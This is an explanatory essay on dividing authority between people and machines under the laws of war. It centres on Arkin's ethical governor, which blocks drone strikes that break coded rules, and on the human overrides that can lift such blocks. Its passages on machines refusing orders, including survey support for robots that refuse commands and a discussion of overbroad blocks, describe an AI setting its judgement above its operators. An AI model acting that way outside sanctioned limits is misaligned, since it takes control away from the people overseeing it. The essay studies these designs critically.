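# Dividing authority between people and machines that enforce the laws of war

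## What an attacker must decide, and how a machine can share the decision

The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, limit how armed forces may fight. Yordanova's *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* traces their modern treaty form to the Geneva Convention of 1864 on the care of wounded soldiers. The main treaty rules about choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977.

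For most of that history only people applied the rules, but software now takes part. Armed forces use decision-support systems, programs that gather, rank or check information for a person who decides. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) reports that one of them, the Maven Smart System, has let the United States significantly raise the volume and tempo of its operations in Iran. Engineers have also proposed machines with more authority. A machine can inform (mark the hospitals on a map), recommend (propose a target or a bomb) or warn (signal that an attack may be unlawful, while leaving it possible). It can also block (refuse to let an attack go ahead, at least until someone with authority overrides the refusal) or fire.

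An ordinary air strike shows where each of these might apply. Suppose an air force believes that its enemy keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, and a commander wants to bomb the warehouse. There are houses across the road and a clinic two streets away.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction, in Article 48 of the Protocol, allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building counts as a military object if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The warehouse qualifies while it holds rockets. It no longer qualifies if the enemy moved them out last week and a merchant now stores grain there, even though the roof looks the same from the air. According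 to Yordanova, the rule is harder to apply now that fighting has moved into cities and private contractors do work that soldiers used to do.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Sari and Evans stress that the rule concerns what the attack's planners expected at the time, not how the attack turned out. The treaty provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A commander might reasonably accept some risk to the houses if the rockets are about to hit a city, but none if the warehouse holds a few crates of rifles.

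Article 57 requires precautions that put the other two rules into practice. An attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it proves unlawful.

Commanders also work under rules of engagement, which are orders rather than law. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, quotes the official American definition, which describes them as directives from a competent military authority that set out when and within what limits forces may start or continue combat. The primer *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* explains that troops must obey the laws of war and any further restrictions in these orders. So the orders can forbid a lawful attack but cannot make an unlawful one lawful. For instance, a headquarters might forbid any bomb within 500 metres of a clinic without a general's consent, in which case bombing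 the warehouse could breach orders without breaking any law.

A machine may enforce orders far more readily than law, because a distance of 500 metres is easy to code and the word "excessive" is not. Military lists can also mix the two. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, provides for a no-strike list of places that forces must spare, some because international law protects them and others as a matter of policy. Hitting a listed place may therefore be a war crime or merely a breach of instructions, depending on why the staff listed it. A separate restricted list holds lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. If software matches the warehouse's coordinates to an entry on these lists, the operator cannot tell from the match whether the law is at stake unless someone has also recorded the reason for the entry.

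### The stages of a strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's doctrine on joint targeting, sets out six steps for attacks at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five by itself, with a much shorter approval process. For planned targets, commanders have usually made most of the decisions already, and the steps serve to confirm them. For the warehouse, it helps to divide the sequence slightly differently, by the decisions someone has to make.

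Somebody first has to find the target. Analysts might notice lorries arriving at the warehouse every night. Software can inform them by sorting through hours of drone footage, or go further and recommend the warehouse as a possible target. If a detected object turns out not to be a target, staff may, under US doctrine, discard the detection or protect the object by adding it to the no-strike list.

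Verification comes next, and it is the first step where a machine's help raises legal questions. In NATO terms, positive identification gives reasonable certainty that a place is a valid military objective, and it has two parts, function and location. An attacker must confirm, for example, that a building still holds rockets and that it is the one the reports describe. Sari and Evans distinguish the factual determinations a machine might make, such as labelling an object as a lorry or finding that no civilians are present, from legal ones, such as classifying the lorry as a military objective. People who rely on either kind keep their own duty to obey the law.

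How sure an attacker must be depends on the circumstances. A headquarters that chooses when to strike can check more than a patrol that has just walked into an ambush. This makes a designer's job harder, because a warning or a block needs a trigger threshold, and Sari and Evans note that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

The attacker must next estimate civilian harm, including how many people sleep in the houses across the road and how far the blast will reach. In the US system, trained and certified staff produce this estimate and pass it to the commander. A machine could do the counting. Sari and Evans describe a commander who delegates only the "more modest task" of determining how many civilians the attack would probably affect, then personally weighs that number against the military advantage. The commander would still have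 to make sure that the count is reliable enough and consider it together with other available information. Similarly, under *JP 3-60*, neither the decision to strike nor the decision to refer a strike upward may rest solely on a mechanistic or numeric process.

Sari and Evans also work through a case of a bad estimate, taken from a set of training cards that a British defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders a quick strike on a system's recommendation, the data on civilian movements prove to be flawed, and the civilian harm is excessive. If the commander expected no civilian harm, proportionality did not apply, and the legal question is whether anyone did enough to verify the target. If the commander expected some harm and thought it acceptable, the question is whether relying on the system was a reasonable use of the information available. The system gave no sign of its uncertainty.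 The cards suggest that the commander might have looked for more intelligence if it had flagged the weak data. The machine could give such a warning without any legal reasoning, as long as it had an accurate measure of the quality of its data.

To choose a weapon, staff must estimate the civilian harm from each type they consider. A smaller bomb, a different fuse or a different angle of attack may destroy the rockets and leave the houses standing. Software can compare many such combinations and recommend one. *JP 3-60* cautions that these estimates hold only for particular conditions, and that small variations can change the effects. If the aircraft has to approach from another direction, the recommendation may no longer be good.

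Someone must then approve the strike. NATO calls the power to do so target engagement authority. A senior commander may delegate it after considering the kind of target, the risk and the likely civilian harm. In the American system, a strike whose expected harm exceeds a set level goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Before approval, staff review the target against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. This is a natural place for a machine to issue a warning, for instance that the newest photograph of the warehouse is four months old, or to block the strike. The software could withhold the release order if the coordinates match an entry on the no-strike list, or if nobody of sufficient rank has signed.

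The aircrew normally release the bomb. Some machines already fire with very little human action, though mostly in defence. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that automatically detects, tracks and engages incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but usually has little time before the gun fires hundreds of rounds.

Aborting the attack remains possible, and may be a duty, until the end. Suppose a bus stops in front of the warehouse while the aircraft is on its final approach. Anyone in the chain of command who sees the bus can call off the attack. Once the bomb has left the aircraft, the only options are those the weapon itself allows, such as steering away on a signal from the crew or in response to its own sensor.

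A machine can hold a great deal of authority at one of these stages and none at the next, so simply calling a weapon "autonomous" hides which stages it controls. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) illustrates this with existing weapons. Some precision-guided munitions move, navigate and trigger by themselves, but they do not pick their targets. A Samsung sentry gun finds its target automatically with motion detectors, but it needs people for triggering, movement and navigation.

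### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses cruder terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, illustrates the first case with a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the engagement.

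DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the American military to give up these terms, partly because the label depends on which process it describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the pilot who presses the release button is in the loop for dropping the bomb on the warehouse. But if software chose the warehouse from a thousand buildings and nobody looked at the other 999, it is much less clear that anyone was in the loop for choosing it.

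He also objects that the terms set no standard for what the person does. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as one who understands the evidence. C-RAM's operator is part of the sequence but has hardly any time to act. Human Rights Watch concedes this problem in its own categories, since it treats an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited.

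Neither phrase specifies who prevails when person and machine disagree. If the pilot orders the strike on the warehouse and the software classifies it as unlawful, the pilot is "in the loop" whether the aircraft would drop the bomb or withhold it, because in both cases no bomb falls without a human command. An operator "on the loop" can halt an attack that the machine has begun, if there is time, but the definition doesn't specify whether the operator can also release an attack that the machine has halted. Firlej and Taeihagh come closer to the issue by including the ability to override a machine's decision in what they call direct control.

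### Four ways to divide the authority

A more useful question is who can start an attack, who can stop it and who can reverse a stop. Four arrangements divide these powers differently. The first is a broad block, in which a machine checks every proposed use of lethal force against coded rules. The leading example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" of 2009. The second is a narrow block, in which a weapon aborts an attack only when it detects protected symbols, protected sites or surrender. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz have proposed this under the name Minimally-just AI. In the third, the machine can warn people but cannot stop an attack. In the fourth, people judge whether the attack is lawful without a machine's opinion, though they may still use cameras, maps and radios.

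| Arrangement | Who can start an attack | Who can stop it | Who can reverse a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad block with human override | A person, or a weapon on a mission that a person has authorised | The machine, for any breach of its coded rules; also a person | A person with the required authority |
| Narrow block fixed before launch | A person | A person, before launch; the weapon, for a short list of cases | Nobody, once the weapon is on its way |
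| Warnings only | A person | A person | A person |
| Unaided human judgement | A person | A person | A person |

The last two rows are identical because a warning leaves formal authority unchanged and affects only what the person knows or believes when using it.

The power to stop fire and the power to release it carry different risks. If someone wrongly stops the strike on the warehouse, the rockets survive and the enemy may launch them, though the attacker can often try again the next day. *JP 3-60* recognises this danger when it tells commanders to balance the risk to civilians against the danger of not engaging an urgent target. If someone wrongly releases the strike, it kills the people in the houses, and no later decision can undo that. But holding fire is not always the safer choice. If a gun wrongly fails to fire at a mortar round falling on a crowded base, people also die within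 seconds.

The choice of arrangement shifts these errors, as some invented figures show. Suppose a commander working alone would approve 5 of every 100 unlawful attacks and refuse 2 of every 100 lawful ones, while a machine working alone would miss 20 of every 100 unlawful attacks and wrongly flag 10 of every 100 lawful ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop an attack, only 1 of every 100 unlawful attacks goes ahead, but about 12 of every 100 lawful ones are blocked. If either can release an attack, almost every lawful attack goes ahead, but so do 24 of every 100 unlawful ones. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because both may be relying on the same outdated map, and a second check then catches much less than these figures imply.

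A commander who can override a machine's block has the power to release fire. The commander can use that power to carry out a lawful attack that the machine blocked by mistake, or an unlawful one that it blocked correctly.

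## How Arkin's ethical governor would block an unlawful attack

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the broad block as a remedy for human misconduct in war. Soldiers often break the law because they are afraid, angry or trying to stay alive, and a machine need not feel fear or anger or protect itself. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects that robots will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and thinks this would spare civilians.

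### Why a machine might show more restraint

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone without need. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour. Although they had received ethics training, 28% of the soldiers and 31% of the marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member reported more violations.

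These findings fit the explanations for war crimes that Arkin collects from military writers. Those explanations include revenge after heavy losses, frustration, inexperience, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

Arkin first argues that robots don't need to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Engineers can also build robots without anger, fear, or the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief. Arkin cites that habit as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. He expects robots to gain better sensors than people have, and to combine reports from many sources faster. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could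 report the violations it recorded, and its presence alone might deter some.

The survey supports Arkin's premise better than his conclusion. It mostly covers how ground troops treated civilians they met, and a check on weapon releases would not stop a soldier from kicking someone. The self-preservation argument is also weaker for drones, whose crews may work from Nevada and are already safe. Arkin partly answers this by citing cases in which investigators faulted drone crews for civilian deaths and by arguing that distance can numb people to killing. But unclear orders and pressure for a body count come from headquarters, and a robot's commanders would face the same pressure when they set its mission.

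### Where the governor sits

The US Army Research Office paid for the work. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the grant was $300,000 over three years and covered a survey of opinion, a design and a working prototype. Arkin built the prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009. It ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions, and controlled a simulated drone.

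The drone has a behavioural controller, software that turns what the sensors detect into proposed actions. If the controller proposes to fire, the command must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", meaning that engineers could add it to an existing robot design. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

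In Arkin's notation, ρ is the response that the controller proposes, and P-unethical is the set of all lethal responses that break a rule. The governor must keep every response in that set from reaching the weapons. If the controller proposes one, the governor replaces it with either the null response, ø, so that the drone does not fire, or a different response that the rules permit. It also notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission, and tells the operator which rule the attack would have broken.

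The governor was one of four components in Arkin's full design, which Park describes in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book. Ethical behavioural control limits the actions the controller can propose, and the governor reviews the actions it does propose. An "ethical adaptor" changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong, and the responsibility advisor makes it possible to assign responsibility to a person. For the tests of the governor, the team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

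### What a coded rule contains

The governor stores each rule as a record with several fields. The one that matters most for the cemetery test looks like this, with the wording simplified:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | No attacks close to cultural landmarks |
| Full description | Attackers may not attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
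| Logical form | Target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark |

The classification field groups rules under headings such as distinction or proportionality so that the program can apply them in order. The descriptions and the origin are for human readers. The program tests only the logical form, a statement that is either true or false. If the statement for this prohibition is true, the attack would violate the prohibition.

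When the governor blocks an attack, its message can use the origin field to show whether the rule comes from law or from orders, which a match on a no-strike list may not show. The message will be wrong if someone filled in the field incorrectly.

Each rule is either a prohibition, which describes a situation in which the robot must not fire, or an obligation, which describes one in which its orders require it to fire. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, while rules of engagement can supply both. This reflects the law well, since the laws of war limit attacks but do not require a commander to make one.

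The prototype also keeps law and orders in separate databases. Prohibitions from the laws of war go into long-term memory and apply to every mission. The design requires permission from two people to change them. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory, so staff can change them between missions without altering the legal prohibitions. Each rule has a switch that turns it on or off, and this switch can record an operator's override.

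One part of the program turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is close to a medical facility", and posts them on a shared "blackboard". The kill zone is the area where the mission's orders allow attacks. The program tests its rules against these statements, which it rewrites every time the controller proposes an action. If the governor detected a bus pulling up beside the target before the drone released its weapon, it could block an attack that it would have allowed a moment earlier.

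The perception system must give each possible target a class, p, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. The program treats the target as identified only if λ reaches a threshold, τ. Whoever prepares the mission chooses τ for each class beforehand. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95, the drone may not attack a group that the system labels as combatants with a certainty of 0.90, though it can fly closer or look from another angle to become more certain. The threshold works only if λ is accurate. If a third of the targets that the system labels as combatants with 0.95 certainty are civilians, the threshold gives very little protection.

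### The order of the checks

The governor's algorithm runs in a fixed order.

1. It starts only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. The responsibility advisor handles the last of these before the mission, in the design that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) present in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.
2. It compares the certainty of the identification with the threshold. If the certainty is too low, the robot does not fire.
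3. It tests every active prohibition. All of them must come out false. If any is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the block and looks for another plan.
4. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true. If none is, the robot does not fire and continues its mission.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable level of civilian harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

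Only then does the last component, the "lethality permitter", let the command through to the weapon.

The fourth step makes the system stricter than a list of prohibitions would be. If the programmers forgot to forbid something, the drone still could not attack unless an order called for it. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin describes the obligation as derived from a human commander. But an obligation can be very general. In one of the simulations it was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which covers every convoy the drone might meet in its kill zone. A commander who gives such an order has not considered any particular convoy.

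The first version of Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's algorithm went straight from the proportionality search to the attack, with no branch for a failed search, although their prototype did block attacks when the search failed. Arkin and colleagues later added an explicit branch that stops the robot from engaging if it cannot achieve proportionality.

### How much harm the prototype allowed

In the fifth step, the program determines how much civilian harm is acceptable. The prototype used a table for this. A person rated the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the program estimated the collateral damage and sorted it into one of four levels.

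| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The team called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to read the table as a proposal for how many civilians an army may kill. Its form still matters, because any such program needs a rule that turns an estimate of harm into a yes or a no. The table resembles the legal rule on proportionality in that a more important target justifies more harm. It differs from the law at the bottom right, where a target of the highest importance justifies "high" damage with no upper limit, even damage that the law would count as excessive. The table also leaves out the hardest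 judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a convoy rates a 2 or a 3, and where "low" damage ends.

The search starts with the most effective weapon for the target. The program tries each release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards the positions that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It bases its estimate of harm on the damage to buildings and the number of people the weapon would kill or injure. If the result is acceptable according to the table, the search ends. Otherwise, the program repeats the process with a less effective weapon.

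Arkin and colleagues connect this search to the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. An older principle, double effect, excuses civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer thought this too lenient and required attackers to also try to reduce those deaths. The program does this when it compares release positions. But the algorithm, as the team wrote it, accepts the most powerful weapon that passes rather than looking for the least harmful one.

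In the sample data for an attack on a small convoy, the team gave the GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, 90% effectiveness and a radius of 2,000 feet within which it might harm civilians. A Hellfire missile had only 20% effectiveness, but a radius of 20 feet. The simulated drone carried four Hellfires, which together would have about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy if each had an independent 20% chance. Article 57 requires an attacker to take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm when choosing a weapon, but not to accept a much lower chance of success, so a commander might still prefer the bomb. However, the program would never compare the two options once the bomb had passed.

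### The gathering in the cemetery

In the first simulated case, the drone flies a set route, looking for enemy forces to attack. It finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are inside the kill zone, and the drone identifies them with enough certainty. The controller proposes to attack.

The governor posts its statements on the blackboard: the target is a group of soldiers, the drone has identified it, it is within the kill zone, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The prototype counts the cemetery as such a landmark. Both halves of the rule on cultural landmarks are therefore true, so the governor blocks the attack at the third step, before reaching the obligations or the search for a weapon. The planning software receives the reason for the block so that it can inform the human commander.

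Arkin and colleagues modelled this case loosely on a real event, which the US military acknowledged on 13 September 2006, according to a summary published that day by the security news site OODA Loop (2006). CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reported that American forces in southern Afghanistan had watched more than 100 Taliban fighters and considered bombing them. They did not strike, after concluding that the fighters were in a cemetery, probably burying men who had died in a coalition operation earlier that day. One officer told NBC News that the team had been excited to find the fighters, then frustrated to realise that the rules of engagement protected them.

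In the real case, the officers held their fire even though they were frustrated, which is one of the emotions Arkin blames for war crimes. This fits poorly with his argument about human weakness. In the simulation, the governor reached the same result as people who followed their orders. To show that it would do better, the team would have needed a case in which people fired wrongly and the governor, with the same information, would have stopped them.

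### The convoy near the hospital

In the second case, the program goes through all five steps. The drone finds an enemy convoy in another kill zone. A hospital is to the west of it, an apartment building full of people is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south.

The program first finds that no prohibition applies and that the order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack. It then selects the GBU-12 and tries different release positions. It rejects one that would put the hospital inside the area where the bomb damages buildings, because the laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building. No rule specifically protects that building, but the target is not important enough to justify so much harm. The program finally finds a position that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian casualties low, and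 it lets the drone attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

The team had rated the military necessity of targets in the area at 2, which allows low collateral damage. At a rating of 1, the governor would have blocked this attack, because no release position removed all danger to civilians. The safety of the people in the taxi therefore depended on one number that someone had entered before the drone took off. A human commander also weighs civilian lives against military advantage, but can do so after looking at the street.

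In Arkin's design, an ethical adaptor compares the actual damage after an attack with the governor's prediction. If the damage is significantly worse, the adaptor adds a × (β − θ) to a running total that Arkin and colleagues label "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. In this formula, β is a weighted score for casualties and damage, θ is a threshold for the individual robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1. As the total grows, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum, it blocks all lethal force until people have reviewed the mission, although the robot can still carry out reconnaissance.

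In one test, a simulated helicopter drone dropped a bomb with an estimated civilian toll of zero. Ground forces then reported two civilian deaths, and the drone detected severe damage to a nearby building. The team set the multiplier *a* to 0.75 for that mission, so an event that scored 40 points above the threshold would have added 30 to a total with a maximum of 100. These values were also arbitrary. The design uses a smaller *a* for more important missions, so the same civilian deaths bring the robot to a halt more slowly. The adaptor can prevent further bad attacks but not the first one.

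### What the simulations showed and what they assumed

Both cases show that, if the statements on the blackboard are true, the program can block an attack that breaks a coded rule, reject a release position that would damage a hospital, and find a less harmful one. This is an achievement, since many people doubted that anyone could turn any of the laws of war into working software. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes these tests as a way to evaluate whether the governor was feasible. The tests did not measure how often it would make mistakes in combat or compare it with human crews.

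The simulated drone also had a great advantage over a real one, because it could reliably recognise the soldiers, the cemetery, the hospital and the taxi. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed accurate identification, even though it was beyond the state of the art in most situations at the time. They believed that machines would eventually surpass people at it. In the 2017 UNODA chapter, Arkin judged that technology of this kind was likely still a decade or two from use in battle. Current systems may or may not be able to identify targets as accurately as he assumed, but the governor depends completely on that accuracy. If the drone mistakes a wedding for a gathering of soldiers, it will kill the guests even if every later step works perfectly.

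### The cemetery rule and the law on cultural property

Even with perfect identification, the rule that blocked the attack on the cemetery does not quite match the law. Its full description closely follows Article 27 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which lists buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity, along with historic monuments and hospitals. But Article 27 requires attackers to spare these places only "as far as possible", and only if they are not being used for military purposes at the time. The coded rule keeps most of the list but omits both conditions.

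Later treaties have exceptions too. The 1954 Hague Convention protects property of great importance to cultural heritage, but allows an attacker to set the protection aside when military necessity imperatively requires it. A 1999 protocol narrows this exception for the states that have joined it. The site must have become a military objective through its function, and the attacker must have no feasible alternative that offers a similar advantage. The protocol also normally reserves the decision for an officer who commands at least a battalion, and requires a warning if circumstances permit. The prototype's rule on hospitals likewise leaves out an exception. It repeats the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, under which hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, but omits the next article, which ends a hospital's protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy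 and ignores a warning to stop.

The coded rule is also broader than the law. It blocks any attack on a target close to a landmark, whereas the treaties forbid attacks directed at the landmark itself. Soldiers beside a monument are not immune, although the attacker must count likely damage to the monument as civilian harm. An ordinary cemetery is usually a civilian object but not cultural property of great importance, and fighters remain lawful targets at a funeral. If no civilians were among the mourners and the bomb would have done only limited damage to the graves, the attack in the simulation may well have been lawful.

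In the real case, the restriction came from orders, according to an NBC report described by CBS News. The military's statement gave no legal reason, saying only that coalition forces held themselves to a higher moral and ethical standard than their enemies. The prototype, however, lists the origin of its rule as "laws of war", so an operator who received its message would think the attack was illegal when it might only have been against policy.

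Engineers could add the exceptions by rewriting the rule to apply unless the enemy is using the site for military purposes, the attacker has no feasible alternative and an officer of sufficient rank has approved. A rule without exceptions needs only a map and the target's position. The approval would be easy to record, but the other two conditions would require the machine to judge what people are doing inside a building and what else the attacking force could do. Each exception removes some wrongful blocks but creates a new way to release a wrongful attack, because the machine may detect military use where there is none.

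Arkin's critics see this as a general problem. In comments published alongside Park's summary, the law professor Philip Alston says that reducing the laws of war to "programmable formulae" is far more problematic than Arkin suggests. Sarah Knuckey, another lawyer, credits Arkin with taking the difficulty seriously but finds some of his writing too optimistic, given how long lawyers have argued about terms such as direct participation in hostilities. Arkin acknowledges much of this in his UNODA chapter, where he notes that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their conditions can mean different things in different contexts, and that they often conflict. The cemetery rule avoids these difficulties because it is much simpler than the law, so it enforces a cruder and stricter standard.

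### Whether blocking too much is a fault

The prototype treats prohibitions as absolute, so in practice it would block some lawful attacks. There is a good case for accepting that. The soldiers in the simulated cemetery were a target of low importance and posed no immediate threat. Wrongly blocking an attack on them would do little harm, because the drone could follow them until they left the cemetery.

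Arkin would probably defend the margin by arguing that robots can act conservatively when identification is uncertain, because they do not need to protect themselves. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy* lists this as the first advantage of robots. Under the governor's design, the planning software can also try a different approach after a block, and the operator learns which rule was involved. Arkin might add that armies often order their troops to do more than the law requires, as the Americans did in Afghanistan.

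Arkin also found some support for this view in the survey that formed the first part of his Army project. Of the participants, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The figures do not represent the public, because the typical participant was a young, educated man from the United States or Western Europe who liked technology. Policymakers and participants with military experience were more inclined than the others to favour the same standards for robots and soldiers.

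The margin has drawbacks that the two simulations did not include. An enemy who learns that drones never fire near a cemetery has a reason to gather or store weapons there. CBS News reported that American officials would not promise always to spare such places, because militants often sought cover in them. An absolute rule could draw fighters to the sites it protects and put the people who use them in more danger. Arkin hoped to protect civilians without making missions less effective, which would be harder if the enemy had a reliable refuge.

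Arkin's argument from self-preservation also has a limit, because soldiers or civilians may be relying on the robot for protection. If the group in the cemetery were firing mortars at a nearby town, holding fire would lead to deaths unless someone had the authority and the time to lift the block.

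## When a human may overrule the block

People can lift a block in Arkin's design through the responsibility advisor, which also prompts them to accept responsibility before a mission starts. Arkin and colleagues presented the advisor partly as an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for a possible war crime. Sparrow thought blaming the commanding officer would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can solve the problem by explicitly accepting responsibility at every step of a robot's deployment.

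A robot might break the law because an operator overrode the governor. It might also do something nobody intended because the coded rules were incomplete or someone applied them badly. Arkin and colleagues therefore assign responsibility to the operator and to the people who write the rules of engagement and translate them into code. They also want the system to verify that military personnel are in charge, arguing that civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

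### What the operator accepts before a mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military identification number and the date of their latest training. A server checks these details and confirms that the operator may conduct the mission.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can read its history or rehearse it in a simulation.
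3. The advisor displays each obligation, meaning each order that requires the robot to fire, one at a time and in plain language. The operator must tick a box for each one. The advisor then shows news reports of related events, with the laws that apply and a rating of how relevant each report is.
4. The advisor displays every prohibition that is new or has changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts each in the same way.
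5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Obligations get more attention than prohibitions because they authorise the attacks and change from mission to mission. Operators are supposed to know the standing prohibitions from their training, so they don't have to tick the same boxes before every flight. But the fourth step will not remind them of any prohibition they have forgotten.

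The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) accepts a similar form of advance consent. It recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity", which can be a person or software, applying criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand. An operator who ticks the box for "Enemy convoys must be engaged" gives this kind of consent.

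Arkin and colleagues wanted the finished system to explain more than the obligation itself. It would show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and works out a proportionate response, and what expert ethicists had concluded about similar missions. An operator who read all this would know far more about the mission than one who saw only a list of targets. But an operator who ticks every box in thirty seconds leaves the same record as one who studies each screen for ten minutes. The typed name shows that someone accepted responsibility, so it's only weak evidence that they understood what they were accepting.

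### Stopping fire and releasing it

During the mission, a variable called permission-to-fire determines whether the weapons can fire. The governor sets it to true or false, and the operator can reverse that setting. Arkin and colleagues compute the final value with an exclusive OR, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final value | Result |
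|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False | The robot does not fire |
| False (do not fire) | True (override) | True | The robot can fire, despite the governor's block |
| True (permission to fire) | False (no override) | True | The robot can fire, as its orders require |
| True (permission to fire) | True (override) | False | The robot cannot fire, because the operator has withdrawn permission |

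The table treats the two overrides alike, but their procedures are very different. One operator, acting alone from the console, can immediately stop an attack that the governor has permitted. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, Arkin compares this control to "a big red button". The system should also tell the operator which firing orders the stop would disregard, but the operator does not have to read any explanation before using it.

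Releasing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen shows each rule the attack would break, why the rule applies, and any relevant expert opinion. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the text of the law, and must acknowledge and tick off each violation separately. If the override goes through, the system logs it and immediately sends a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin hopes the prospect of this report will discourage illegal attacks.

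The governor keeps checking an attack after an override, but it can no longer stop it and can only advise the operator. If the attack would still break a rule when the operator is about to fire, Arkin and colleagues recommend a "two-trigger" pull, in which the system displays a short warning and lets the operator fire only after confirming. The warning can also include a reminder that no order requires the attack.

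Arkin and colleagues adapted the two-person requirement from a safety rule that also appears in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The original rule requires at least two independent, validated messages in the proper sequence, each from a separate action, before any weapon can fire. It guards mainly against accidents, such as a stray signal or a single mistaken keystroke, and one operator could satisfy it by performing two actions. Arkin and colleagues apply the rule only to overrides and require the messages to come from two different people or command posts, so a second party must agree to the release.

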